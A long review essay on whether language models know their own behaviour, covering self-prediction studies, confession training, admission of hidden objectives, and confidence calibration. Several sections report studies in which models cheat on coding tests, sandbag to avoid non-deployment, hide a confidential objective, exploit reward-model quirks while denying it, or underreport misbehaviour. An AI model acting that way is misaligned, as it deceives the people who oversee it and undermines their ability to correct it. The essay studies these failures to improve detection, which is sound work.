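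On the dilemmas, GPT-5.2's predictions of what it would choose after reasoning were closer to its actual reasoned choices than its immediate answers were. Naphade and colleagues conclude that the model has access to its longer-term behaviour. But asking for a prediction may only have made the model consider the dilemma more carefully. When they looked for a mechanism in a different model, Qwen3-32B, they found that asking for a prediction spread the model's attention over more of the text, which they interpret as a broader analysis of the dilemma. Asking what a thoughtful adviser would decide might have the same effect, but they didn't report trying this.

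Explanations provide another kind of evidence. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models make yes-or-no judgements and explain them. One question might be whether a patient has heart disease, given his age, blood pressure and other details. A second model then predicted what the first would say about a slightly different patient, with and without reading the explanation. The researchers measured the benefit as

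(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without),

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. If accuracy rises from 80 to 85 per cent, the benefit is a quarter. It ranged from 11 to 37 per cent, and explanations by the model itself helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger.

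Mayne and colleagues attribute this advantage to self-knowledge. But some explanations were badly misleading. GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue towards four men when swerving would have killed four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Depending on the model, 5 to 15 per cent of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer.

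### The same question about AI agents in general

All these studies compare a model with outsiders, but they don't control for what the model knows about AI assistants in general. A model that says it would rarely lie under pressure may be right because AI assistants rarely do. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) therefore asked each question twice, once about the model ("you") and once about capable AI agents in general. If the model knows something specific to itself, the first answer should match its behaviour better than the second.

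The study used nine behavioural evaluations. Five measured demographic bias, exam knowledge, giving in to a user who disputes a correct answer, picking wrong answers that earn more points, and lying under pressure. The other four put the model to work as an agent. One put it under escalating pressure to misuse a tool, and another gave it a chance to blackmail someone or leak documents. In the last two, it handled airline bookings, and the researchers counted how often it broke the airline's policy or passed the customer to a human. The twelve entries were six small or medium-sized models and three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) each tested twice, with reasoning on and with it off.

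Each evaluation covers several conditions. For giving in to users, a condition is an exam subject, and the measured rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer in that subject. A model that gives in more often on law than on physics should predict a higher rate for law. Blandfort and Pawar scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates and counted a constant prediction as zero. They chose the wording of the questions on one part of the data and took these averages from the rest:

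| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| The model on itself, after seeing its record in other conditions | 0.19 |
| An outside model that sees the same record | 0.28 |
| The model on itself, after seeing the exact test items | 0.24 |
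| The model on AI agents in general, after seeing the same items | 0.28 |
| The other models on themselves, with the same items, averaged | 0.35 |
| The other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

More information helped. The general question did about as well as the one about "you", since the gap between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error. The score of 0.35 is probably higher partly because averaging cancels out the quirks of individual answers. A fairer comparison scores each model's answers separately against every model's behaviour. In that comparison, the answers scored 0.27 against the behaviour of the model that gave them and 0.25 against the behaviour of the other models.

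On the four evaluations where the researchers could compare them, the frontier models' direct self-reports were only 0.02 better than the smaller models', though the uncertainty was too large to rule out a real gain. Where the frontier models were better at predicting their own behavior, they were also better at predicting other models' behavior.

The one consistent effect of first-person wording was to make predictions more flattering to the model. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted a rate for themselves that was on average 15 percentage points lower than for a generic agent. The difference was 9 points when they were shown the exact items. On exam knowledge, where a high score is good, naming the model raised the prediction. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is more tentative than the comparisons they had planned.

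Their examples suggest why this happens. When asked what they would do, models often stated a policy ("I would not") and gave a rate of exactly zero, but when asked about a typical assistant, they estimated a frequency. A stated policy may work as a commitment, but it poorly predicts what the model will do.

### How much was there to know?

A low correlation can mean that the model lacks self-knowledge or that the measurement is poor. If a model gives in on 30 per cent of questions about law, a sample of 20 questions might well show a rate of 20 or 40 per cent. Even predictions that equalled the true rate for every subject wouldn't match such measurements perfectly. The highest correlation that can be expected is called the noise ceiling.

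Blandfort and Pawar estimated the ceiling, which is the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach, by simulating repeated measurements and taking the square root of the correlation between them. If two sets of measurements would correlate at 0.64, the ceiling is about 0.8. They left out cases where the correlation between measurements was below 0.5 or the model always behaved the same way. In the remaining cases, self-predictions from the exact items typically reached 27 per cent of the ceiling, so noise doesn't explain most of the failure.

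There must also be differences between models for a model to know about. If r is the correlation between a model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the others, and c is the noise ceiling, the share of reliable variation that belongs to that model is about

1 − (r/c)².

With r at 0.6 and c at 0.8, the share is about 44 per cent. It was about 4 per cent for exam knowledge, because the same subjects are hard for every model, and as high as 97 per cent in the airline tasks. A failure of self-knowledge therefore means little for exam knowledge and more in the airline tasks.

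In the airline tasks, answers to the personal question did correlate more strongly than answers to the general one, both with policy violations (0.11 versus −0.09) and with handing customers over (0.22 versus 0.02). But other models' averaged answers correlated more strongly with violations (0.24) and about as strongly with handovers (0.21), and each correlation is based on only seven conditions. The models saw only the start of what could be a long conversation, so they may have failed because they couldn't foresee how it would go.

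The study has other limits. A model might recognise a public test and behave unusually well on it. The researchers also can't fully distinguish a model that doesn't know its tendencies from one that knows them and misreports them.

### Training changes the behaviour it describes

A developer might respond by training a model on a record of its own behaviour. Suppose the model agrees with 70 per cent of a certain kind of statement, and the developer fine-tunes it to report that figure. The training changes the weights that determine how often it agrees. If it now agrees with 60 per cent, the figure it reports is out of date, and training it to report 60 may change its behaviour again. The developer needs to reach a point where correcting the description no longer changes the behaviour.

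Blandfort and Pawar trained four models to predict how much more readily they endorse a behaviour when doing so means answering "yes" than when it means answering "no". This tendency varies a great deal between models, so general knowledge of AI assistants is little help in predicting it. All four models became better at predicting their own tendency, but the training also changed the tendency itself, about five times as much in Llama-3.3-70B as in Gemma-4-31B. Gemma nearly reached a stable point in one round.

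The gains didn't carry over consistently across the nine evaluations. On demographic bias, self-reports improved for all four models. For three of them, predictions based on other models' average behaviour also improved, even though those predictions don't use the model's own answers. Some of the improvement in these three models therefore came from training making their behaviour more typical.

Blandfort and Pawar also repeated the kind of training that Binder and colleagues used. Llama's accuracy at predicting features of single responses rose from 45.8 to 73.6 per cent, but the correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour in the evaluations barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19. Three other models showed much the same pattern. Blandfort and Pawar hypothesise, without having examined the models' internal activity, that information about a single response is already present in that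 activity as the model processes the prompt, so training only has to teach the model to read it out. How often a model behaves a certain way across many situations may not be represented in any one run.

### Do the findings conflict?

The studies appear to disagree more than they do, because they ask for different kinds of self-prediction and use different outsiders.

| Study | Training in self-prediction? | What the model predicts or reports | Compared with | Advantage? |
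|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Yes | A feature of one short response | Another model trained on its behaviour | Yes, 13 to 17 points for Llama and GPT-4o |
| Binder and colleagues | Yes | Whether it would change its answer | Another model trained on its behaviour | No |
| Plunkett and colleagues | Not at first | Weights behind many choices | The same model before fine-tuning | Yes |
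| Naphade and colleagues | No | Words, choices, prompts and clues | Other models | Yes |
| Mayne and colleagues | No | Reasons for a yes-or-no judgement | Other models' explanations | Yes |
| Blandfort and Pawar | No | Rates across many situations | A question about AI agents in general, and other models | No clear one |

Models seem to predict their own behavior best when they can run the case through their own network, as they can with a short response. Their advantage over the alternatives is small or absent when they have to say how often they do something. Binder's and Blandfort's studies both cover giving in to users, and neither found that a model predicted itself better than the alternatives did on this topic.

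Mayne and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with Blandfort and Pawar's, since both studied recent models without special training. One difference is that Mayne and colleagues gave the models a particular patient's details and did not ask them to predict their own general tendencies. An explanation can reflect how the model weighed those details even if the model cannot predict how it treats patients in general.

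The rest of a model's advantage in predicting itself may come from the choice of outsider. Naphade and colleagues compared models with other models but didn't ask them what a typical assistant would say. A model could also answer that question by running the prompt through its own network, and its answer might then fit its own behaviour best. Adding the question to Introspect-Bench would show whether a model's advantage depends on being asked about itself.

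### "Someone gives in, but is it me?"

In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova argues that reports like these aren't introspection. She draws on Shoemaker's observation that someone can be wrong about whether she is hungry, but if she feels hungry, it makes no sense for her to wonder whether the hungry person is her. Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification. Zakharova thinks that introspection requires this immunity, and that language models lack it because they judge themselves from public text.

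Zakharova gives the example of someone who rereads a muddled paragraph they wrote and concludes that its author was anxious. They may be right, but they would have drawn the same conclusion about a stranger's paragraph. Zakharova says the same is true of a model that infers its temperature from a sentence it wrote about elephants, and she suggests testing whether models judge their own text better than other models' text. Song and colleagues made that comparison and found that models had no advantage in judging their own text.

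Blandfort and Pawar's results extend her objection to behaviour. They suggest that models describe themselves using a general picture of AI assistants that they learned from text. Such a description fits other systems nearly as well, so it makes sense to ask, "Someone gives in to users, but is it me?"

The objection fits Binder and colleagues' main result less well. GPT-4o and Llama were trained on the same examples of Llama's behaviour, but GPT-4o predicted that behaviour much less accurately than Llama did, so Llama must have used something besides public text. Even so, the training shows how easily a model can learn to answer questions about itself with another model's behaviour. The researchers asked GPT-4o what "your" response would be and trained it to give Llama's.

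A model can also make the opposite mistake. When Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict how another named model would do on exam questions, the predictions fitted the predicting model (0.28) better than the named one (0.21). People do something similar when they use their own belief about the date of the Battle of Hastings to say what Louise thinks. The immunity Zakharova has in mind only rules out mistaking someone else's state for one's own, so this result doesn't strictly violate it. But it suggests that information from a model's own processing isn't marked as its own. The finding is provisional, because it comes from the data used to choose settings, and a related self-advantage on exam questions disappeared in the final test.

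Zakharova's argument threatens the claim that models introspect, but even if models lack this immunity, they could still have self-knowledge of the interpretive kind Carruthers describes. The larger problem for a company is that the models' descriptions were mostly inaccurate.

### Is there anyone to know?

Zakharova's other, more basic objection is that introspection takes time and needs a subject who lasts through it. She relies on the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that a person persists when the right causal links, such as memories and lasting intentions, connect her earlier and later states. In a conversation with a language model, the software feeds the whole text back into the model at every turn, and different computers may handle different turns. Following the philosopher Jonathan Birch, Zakharova argues that this written record isn't the right kind of link. On this view, the apparent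 speaker no more introspects than a character in a novel who keeps an introspective diary.

None of the experiments tests this directly, because a correct prediction doesn't show that a lasting subject made it. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were lasting subjects and still misjudged what had influenced them. But the fine-tuning studies show a lasting connection other than a written record. Training on risky choices changes a model's weights, and weeks later those weights can affect both its choices and its self-descriptions. Zakharova could reply that a stable disposition isn't a psychological life, since a glass also stays fragile for weeks.

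She also accepts that someone might think a subject could exist for only a single run through the network and introspect in that time. Such a subject would have time to simulate itself, but not to know that it had kept its word since Monday.

### What does "I" refer to?

When the office agent says "I never send customer records outside the company", the sentence could be about at least three different things, and we can't check it until we know which one.

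A model's "I" could refer to its weights. Most of the tests rely on something like this reading, since they compare a model's answer in one conversation with its behaviour in others. But the weights alone don't determine how a model behaves. Blandfort and Pawar counted the same weights with reasoning on and off as two entries, and Claude Sonnet 5 answered a question in one setting that it refused in the other. Plunkett and colleagues' models could also choose as Macbeth or as any of 99 other shoppers, and they reported different priorities for each. If such a model reports caring about ceilings when it chooses as Macbeth, the report describes Macbeth's preferences.

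"I" could also refer to the system in this conversation, with its instructions and everything it has done so far. That system may have good evidence about itself, such as a list of the emails it has sent. Blandfort and Pawar found that records help, but that models gained no more from reading their own record than from reading another model's.

The third candidate is a character that training has taught the model to play. Murray Shanahan describes dialogue systems as playing a role, and says that the character can have beliefs and desires that the model lacks. This would explain why some models called themselves harmful after harmful training, since the training could have changed both the character and its self-description. It would also explain why reports from different companies' models are so alike, if the companies all train their models to play a similar helpful assistant.

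On that reading, a general description of AI assistants might be quite accurate about the character but false of the office agent, which has its own instructions, settings and tools.

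## Can a model recognise that it has broken a norm?

A model that can't predict how often it will break an airline's policy may still be able to tell, after handling a booking, that it broke the policy. Recognising a violation is in one respect easier than predicting one, because the text the model is processing includes a record of what it did.

An agent's ability to judge whether it has broken a norm is easy to confuse with its ability to state the norm or to correct course. Suppose the office agent has emailed the spreadsheet of customers' birthdays to the print shop. It can state the norm if, when asked, it answers that customer records must stay inside the company. It can judge its compliance if it can review the email and conclude that it broke this rule. It can correct course if that conclusion leads it to ask the print shop to delete the file and to send only the card design next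 time. Most recent research is about how models judge their compliance.

### How norms reach a model

Many of a model's norms start in its developer's written specification of how it should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, explains that a system message (the instructions at the start of the text) can override the spec's "system"-level norms but not its "root"-level ones.

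Writing a specification doesn't change a model, so developers train models on it. They may have the model practise reasoning about the text before it answers, or they may reward answers that comply with it.

Task instructions can also include norms. In *Truthgate* (2026), researchers gave a Claude Sonnet model coding tasks that tempted it to cheat. It cheated less often when they added the sentence "Do not special-case tests to make them pass." It also cheated less when they instead told it only that a person would review the work or that the session was being recorded. Neither statement contains a rule about tests, so the model had probably learned in training that such cheating was wrong.

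### Training a model to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train models to judge their own compliance. The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to produce a second output, which they call a confession, after its answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions and other norms that applied to its answer, including unstated ones, assesses whether the answer met each of them, and notes any ambiguities or close calls.

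During training, the researchers reward the answer for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and compliance. A separate reward model scores the confession only on how complete and accurate it is, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheats and then admits it therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for admitting it.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model didn't count carefully, but wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence. In its confession, it marked the word-count instruction as not met.

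Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty should usually be the easiest way to earn the confession reward. Suppose a coding task is so hard that a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving it, but a 50 per cent chance of fooling the judge with a program that only appears to work. The model will earn more by cheating. It might also fool the judge half the time if it denies the cheating in its confession. But a model that has cheated can often show exactly how. If the judge accepts such admissions more than half the time, the model will earn more by admitting that it cheated than by denying it.

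OpenAI's researchers tested this with a judge that was bad at counting words. During training, the model learned to fool the judge about its answers with tricks like false word counts. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

The argument is weaker for breaches that are hard to find. If the judge can't spot a breach, a confession that omits it may score as well as one that includes it, and a complicated admission may fail to convince the judge. Barak and colleagues accept that a model might confess honestly to what people ask about but omit problems nobody knew to ask about.

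### Missed and false admissions

A model can fail to admit a breach, or admit one that never happened. How likely an admission is to be true also depends on how common breaches are. In the following invented example, an agent carries out 1,000 tasks and breaks a norm in 50 of them.

| | Breach | No breach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent admits a breach | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Agent admits nothing | 10 | 855 | 865 |
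| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The agent admits 40 of its 50 breaches, or 80 per cent, and makes a false admission in only 10 per cent of the other 950 tasks. Because there are so many more tasks without a breach, only 40 of its 135 admissions, or 30 per cent, are true. The admissions are still useful, because someone who checks those 135 tasks will find the 40 breaches without reading the other 865 tasks.

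OpenAI reports that missed admissions averaged 4.4 per cent across its tests. This appears to be a share of all runs, not of breaches. In the invented example, this measure would be 1 per cent (10 of 1,000 runs), although the agent fails to admit a fifth of its breaches.

*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the research, gives a fuller breakdown for five tests of hallucination, in which a model states falsehoods as fact. The model hallucinated and admitted it in 39.2 per cent of cases, and hallucinated without admitting it in 2.9 per cent. It neither hallucinated nor claimed to have done so in 42.2 per cent, and falsely admitted to hallucinating in 11 per cent. About 5 per cent of cases are unaccounted for, but in the rest, the model missed about 7 per cent of its hallucinations and made false admissions about 21 per cent of the time when it hadn't hallucinated. If a model broke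 a norm in 50 of 1,000 tasks, those rates would produce about 47 true admissions and 196 false ones.

When the model misbehaved, it confessed at least half the time in 11 of 12 tests and less than half the time in the other. OpenAI attributes almost all the missed confessions to confusion rather than concealment, for example because an instruction was ambiguous or the model did not notice its mistake.

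Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had behaved well, its confessions were mostly right even before training. Training mainly improved the confessions it made after misbehaving, in which it more often stated that it had failed to meet an objective instead of saying that it was unsure. Training may therefore have made the model more thorough rather than more honest.

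Confessions appeared to get worse on a test of sandbagging (performing badly on purpose). The test included a warning that the model would not be deployed if it scored above 50 per cent. In most of the apparent misses, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly say it had done so to stay below the threshold. Without that reason, a reader couldn't tell sandbagging from ordinary failure.

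### Admitting a hidden objective

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, used much simpler training. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a school-level question and then said truthfully whether its answer was right. Half of the answers were wrong. They then gave it longer tasks with a hidden objective. In one, they instructed it to book flights for a group of visitors only on American Airlines, even though those flights cost far more, and to keep this objective confidential.

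When asked, the original GPT-4.1 never admitted to a hidden objective. The fine-tuned model nearly always did, and it made false admissions in at most 1 per cent of cases. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives it admitted with the share of its admissions that were true, was 0.98; the original's was 0. When questioned further, the fine-tuned model revealed 28 to 100 per cent of the details, depending on the task.

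However, the model admitted the objective whether or not it had carried it out. The questions therefore tested its willingness to disclose its instructions more than its ability to judge its own actions. Admitting the objective also broke the instruction to keep it secret, and the training made the model less obedient in general. When a system instruction conflicted with a user's, the model followed the system instruction 61 per cent of the time, down from 72 per cent.

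Teaching a model to give wrong answers also makes it less accurate. In a 2026 follow-up, Chaurasia, Tan and Li trained GPT-4.1 in a similar way and tested it on factual questions that the original model could answer. It got 48 per cent of them wrong. When they instead trained it on mistakes it already made, it got only 11 per cent wrong but admitted hidden objectives much less reliably.

### Judging when asked and reporting unasked

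A model may recognise a problem in a record when asked about it directly and still leave it out of its report. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol logs in which an agent had sent a query and never received the results it needed to answer the user. When Rocchia asked directly whether any data was missing, the model answered yes for all 110 logs.

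Rocchia then asked the model to answer the user in 100 of these cases and to add a structured record with a section for anything unresolved. The model wrote that nothing was unresolved in 71 of the 100 records, and in 70 in a second run. In the second run, the record mentioned the missing data only when the answer did too.

In a separate condition, Rocchia added the sentence "Be honest in your response." This reduced the number of responses that didn't mention the problem from 73 to 9 in 100, but 83 still gave an answer based on incomplete data, with a caveat. The logs described another agent's actions, so the study doesn't directly test what a model reports about its own conduct.

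In *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) gave four models a tool for reporting their own misbehaviour. When using it was optional, the models reported only about 16 per cent of cases and none of the most serious ones. In tests reported on Anthropic's alignment blog, one model disclosed a secret change to its work only when asked directly, while several others disclosed theirs. Models also predict less harmful behaviour from themselves than from AI agents in general, so a developer shouldn't take a model's silence as a sign of compliance.

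### From judging to correcting

OpenAI presents confessions as a way to reveal bad behaviour, not to prevent it. Li and colleagues found no significant change after training in how often the model completed its hidden objectives. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained agents to report misbehaviour as it happened. This caught more misbehaviour than outside monitors of similar ability did, but left the agents' conduct largely unchanged.

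To test whether an agent that recognises it has broken a norm will then correct its behaviour, researchers could ask it to confess halfway through a task and then let it continue. If the office agent admitted emailing a customer record and sent no more, its judgement might have caused the change, or the request might have reminded it of the rule. A second group of agents should therefore receive a reminder without being asked to confess. *Truthgate* shows why this comparison is needed, since adding a single sentence reduced cheating.

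### Could an outside reader have written the confession?

The model in OpenAI's example confessed that its sentences were the wrong length, which it could have found out by counting the words, as any reader could. Barak and colleagues point out that the confessing model has the same weights as the model that wrote the answer and can use the hidden states from that answer. They leave open whether this makes its confessions more accurate than confessions about another model's transcripts.

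Li and colleagues made a similar comparison by questioning their fine-tuned model about transcripts from the original GPT-4.1. The fine-tuned model became slightly worse at detecting hidden objectives and lost more of the details. However, it is itself a version of GPT-4.1, and any reader with access to the instructions could have found the objective there.

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) tested an outside reader more directly. They started with a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented quirks of a reward model and never to admit doing so. One such quirk was a preference for answers that mention a country's population in parentheses. Dietz and colleagues fine-tuned an add-on that stays off while the model answers, then turns on to review the answer. None of the add-on's training examples contained the quirks.

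| Reviewer | Bad answers caught | Good answers cleared |
|---|---|---|
| The model without the add-on | 0% | 100% |
| The model with the add-on | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |

The ordinary Llama caught far fewer bad answers, but it had no training as a reviewer, which may explain part of the gap. The best version of the add-on processed the whole text again with the add-on switched on, rather than reusing the hidden states from when the model wrote its answer. It may therefore have drawn on knowledge of habits stored in the model's weights, without any trace of how the model produced that particular answer. If so, an outsider with a list of the quirks might have done just as well.

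An outside reviewer may sometimes recognise a model's mistakes better than the model does. Chaurasia and colleagues showed two fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 wrong answers and asked whether they were correct. Each version rejected 89 per cent of the wrong answers that it would never give. Of the wrong answers they tended to give, one version rejected 47 per cent and the other 27 per cent. A model finds its own mistakes plausible, so a reviewer that makes different mistakes could catch some that the model misses.

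### Has the model learned which admissions earn a reward?

A model might also confess because training has taught it when admissions earn a reward. We would expect the false admissions in OpenAI's hallucination tests if the model had learned to admit faults whenever it was unsure.

Li and colleagues' results are harder to explain this way. Their training exchanges contained no hidden objectives, and the fine-tuned model made almost no false admissions. They also trained the model on hard questions that it consistently got wrong. When they trained it to say that its wrong answers were false, it mostly stopped admitting hidden objectives. Much of the effect returned when they instead trained it to say that those answers were true, as it apparently believed. Both versions included the same mix of admissions and denials, so the model seems to have learned to report what it takes to be true.

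Chaurasia and colleagues complicate this explanation. They trained one version of the model on wrong answers it gave often and another on wrong answers it gave rarely. The two versions were about equally good at admitting hidden objectives, although the model presumably believed the common mistakes more strongly. Their test was exploratory, and they don't know why the source of the wrong answers matters so much.

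### An experiment to separate the explanations

To test for self-knowledge, researchers need cases in which keeping a norm and breaking it leave the same visible record. Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, could provide such cases. Suppose researchers tell a model to do its best on a test, but add that it will not be deployed if it scores above 50 per cent. The model gives one-word answers without written reasoning. It will get some questions wrong that it reliably gets right when there is no threshold, and others wrong that it never gets right. Only the first kind of error suggests that it broke the instruction, but researchers can't tell the two kinds apart from the answers alone.

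The researchers would then ask for a confession about each answer from the model and from a second model with the same confession training. The second model must be a different one, because a fresh copy of the first would compute the same hidden states from the same text. As in Ashuach and colleagues' study, the comparison should focus on questions that only one of the two models can answer. If the first model identified its own deliberate failures better than the second model did, it would have to be using something besides the transcript.

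To test whether the model had learned only which admissions earn a reward, the researchers should leave sandbagging out of the confession training. They could also include answers that break no norm but appear to, such as an honest mistake followed by an apology. A model that had learned only what the faults it is rewarded for admitting look like would confess to these too.

Even a model that passed the test might be reasoning from what it knows it can answer, rather than from any trace of having held back. On an account like Carruthers's, such reasoning could still be self-knowledge.

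A company often doesn't need to know which explanation is right. An email to a print shop is visible in the log, for example, so the company can use whichever reviewer finds more breaches for the money. The explanation matters when a breach depends on the model's reasons and the transcript doesn't reveal them. Written reasoning may become less helpful in these cases, since OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in it. The explanation would also matter if the company changed its rules, because a model that had only learned which admissions earn a reward might keep confessing to breaches of the old rules.

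## Would self-knowledge make an agent more reliable?

The office agent could become more reliable in use without making fewer mistakes. If the company knows when the agent is likely to be wrong, it can have a person check only those cases. The company could use the agent's own confidence to identify them, but only if that confidence is lower for wrong answers than for right ones.

### Confidence that picks out the errors

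In an invented example, two agents each get 900 of 1,000 tasks right. Agent A says it is 90 per cent confident every time, while Agent B is sometimes nearly certain and sometimes doubtful.

| | Stated confidence | Tasks | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Agent B, nearly certain | 99% | 800 | 792 | 8 |
| Agent B, doubtful | 54% | 200 | 108 | 92 |

Both agents are perfectly calibrated, because each stated confidence equals the share of those tasks that the agent gets right. But agent A's confidence doesn't help locate its errors. If the company sends agent B's 200 doubtful tasks to a person who spots every mistake, she will catch 92 of that agent's 100 errors. If she checks 200 of agent A's tasks at random, she will catch about 20.

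If each check costs £2 and each uncaught error costs £50, the company should check all of agent A's work, at a cost of £2,000, because leaving it unchecked would cost £5,000. With agent B, it would pay £400 to check the doubtful tasks and lose another £400 to the eight uncaught errors, for a total of £800.

An agent can also separate right answers from wrong ones without being calibrated. If agent B said "60 per cent" instead of 99 and "50 per cent" instead of 54, the company could still send the same 200 tasks for checking. It could also correct the figures using past results. Agent A's figures can't be improved this way, because they are the same for every task. Similarly, Liu and colleagues report that adjusting a language model's temperature can't make up for confidence that contains too little information about which answers are right.

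Researchers, including Ashuach and colleagues, often use AUC to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Agent A scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and agent B scores 0.9.

A high AUC may partly reflect how good a system is at the task. Psychologists therefore also use the M-ratio,

M = meta-d′/d′,

where d′ measures how well the system does the task and meta-d′ measures how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, expressed on the same scale. A ratio of 1 means that the confidence captures all the information behind the answers, and a lower ratio means that some of it is lost. According to Liu and colleagues, one study found that ranking models by M-ratio exactly reversed their ranking by AUC. The M-ratio suits a researcher who wants to compare models' self-monitoring. A company should also look at how many errors remain after checking, since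 a weak model with a perfect M-ratio may still make more mistakes than it can afford.

### How informative is a model's confidence?

In a July 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues conclude that models are generally weak to moderate at giving their right answers more confidence than their wrong ones. Some commercial models did this better than people on particular tasks, such as predicting American football results, but these experiments often had fewer than 50 questions. Models are also often overconfident and, unlike people, have trouble adjusting their confidence after a task to reflect how well they did.

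The results depend on how researchers measure a model's confidence. When they asked models for a number from 0 to 100, over three-quarters of the answers fell on three values. A scale from 0 to 20 gave more informative answers. Stated confidence produced M-ratios of about 0.62 to 0.92 in some models, and confidence calculated from token probabilities produced ratios of about 0.85 to 1.05 in others. Because the models differed, these ranges don't show that a model loses information when it states its confidence.

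More reasoning doesn't necessarily improve a model's ability to judge its own answers. In one study of digit-manipulation tasks, long written reasoning improved models' answers but made it harder for them to judge whether those answers were right.

A model can also state a confidence level because people usually express that much confidence about similar questions. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) therefore tests whether models act on their confidence, without asking them to report it. In the Delegate Game, a model first sees how a simulated teammate did on 50 questions. To maximise the team's score, it must then choose whether to answer each new question itself or let the teammate answer. Ackerman tested 17 models, released between February 2024 and August 2025, on a set of difficult science questions and a set of obscure factual ones. Each set had a multiple-choice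 and a short-answer version.

Ackerman had already recorded how each model answered the same questions outside the game. A model that can predict its own errors should delegate the questions it got wrong. It might also delegate questions just because they look hard, so Ackerman used partial correlations, which measure how closely two things are related after accounting for others. The controls included the question's subject, its length and, for some models, their own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. Many models still tended to keep questions they had answered correctly, but the correlation never exceeded 0.3, where 1 is perfect.

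A model can be confident and wrong, so Ackerman also measured how uncertain models were. For multiple-choice questions, the measure was the entropy of the probabilities they gave the options,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of option i. Entropy is zero when a model puts all the probability on one option and highest when it treats them all as equally likely. Its correlation with delegation reached almost 0.5 in the best case.

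The models seem to have had some information about their own uncertainty but used it poorly. Nearly 30 per cent of the question features that predicted delegation also predicted better performance by the models. For example, several models were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they did better than average on them. Some models rarely delegated even when the teammate had answered every question correctly. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet ever helped its team score higher than the better of its two members, by 5.4 percentage points on the multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 on the short-answer factual ones.

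Newer models generally did better, so current ones may do better still. But the design makes it hard to tell how much of their success comes from detecting an internal state. As Ackerman acknowledges, developers may have trained some models on which kinds of question they tend to get wrong.

### When should people rely on an agent's advice?

People often trust an AI system more when it expresses high confidence, even if its advice is wrong. Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025) argue in *Metacognitive sensitivity* that people also need to know how well the system's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

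They draw on experiments with pairs of people. In one, both members of a pair judged which of two displays contained a pattern with higher contrast, then discussed any disagreements. Pairs with similar eyesight did better together than either member did alone, but when one member saw much better than the other, the pair did worse than its better member alone. The results fit the idea that partners told each other how confident they were and gave more weight to the more confident judgment. In later work, pairs gained more from cooperating when their members' confidence better distinguished right judgments from wrong ones.

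Suppose a clerk doing the 1,000 tasks in the earlier example herself would get 80 per cent right. She should always accept agent A's answer, since it is right 90 per cent of the time and never signals which answers are doubtful. With agent B, she should accept the answers it is 99 per cent sure of and use her own for the 200 doubtful tasks. If she gets 80 per cent of those right too, together they will get 952 of the 1,000 right. The gain will be smaller if the tasks that are hard for the agent are also hard for her.

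Lee and colleagues propose that an AI system should report its long-run accuracy and how informative its confidence has been, as well as its confidence in each answer. Their article contains no new experiments, and they say researchers still need to test whether such reports improve decisions. They also leave open whether the system should report how informative its confidence is or whether an outside monitor would do this more reliably. In the example, the company could calculate agent B's long-run accuracy and how informative its confidence has been from a record of its answers, so agent B would only need to supply its confidence in each new answer.

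### Is reliability enough?

Policymakers often call for "trustworthy AI". Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, argue that people don't need to trust AI morally and only need to know how reliable it is. They use "moral trust" to mean expecting someone to do the right thing for the right reasons. Current AI systems don't recognise moral reasons, so we can't trust them in this sense. Dorsch and Deroy also argue that we would gain little from such trust even if it were possible.

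Dorsch and Deroy's main example is a program used in American child welfare services. It analyses a family's records and gives a score of up to 20 for the likelihood that the services will become involved in the long term. An official called a screener uses the score to help decide whether to open an investigation, and has to work out whether it is right in this case. Even if the program cared about children, that wouldn't tell her whether the score was right. She also needs a figure for the program's confidence in the score, because a score of 18 should affect her decision more if the confidence is 80 per cent than if it is 20 per cent. Dorsch and Deroy also want the program to explain this figure, for example by stating how much lower it would have been without a parent's recent drug charge.

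Dorsch and Deroy accept that moral trust is useful when someone has no track record. You might let your partner cut your hair for the first time because you know they care how you will feel about it. But Dorsch and Deroy limit their argument to decision-support systems trained on data with known correct answers. Developers can measure how reliable such systems are, so users don't need moral trust.

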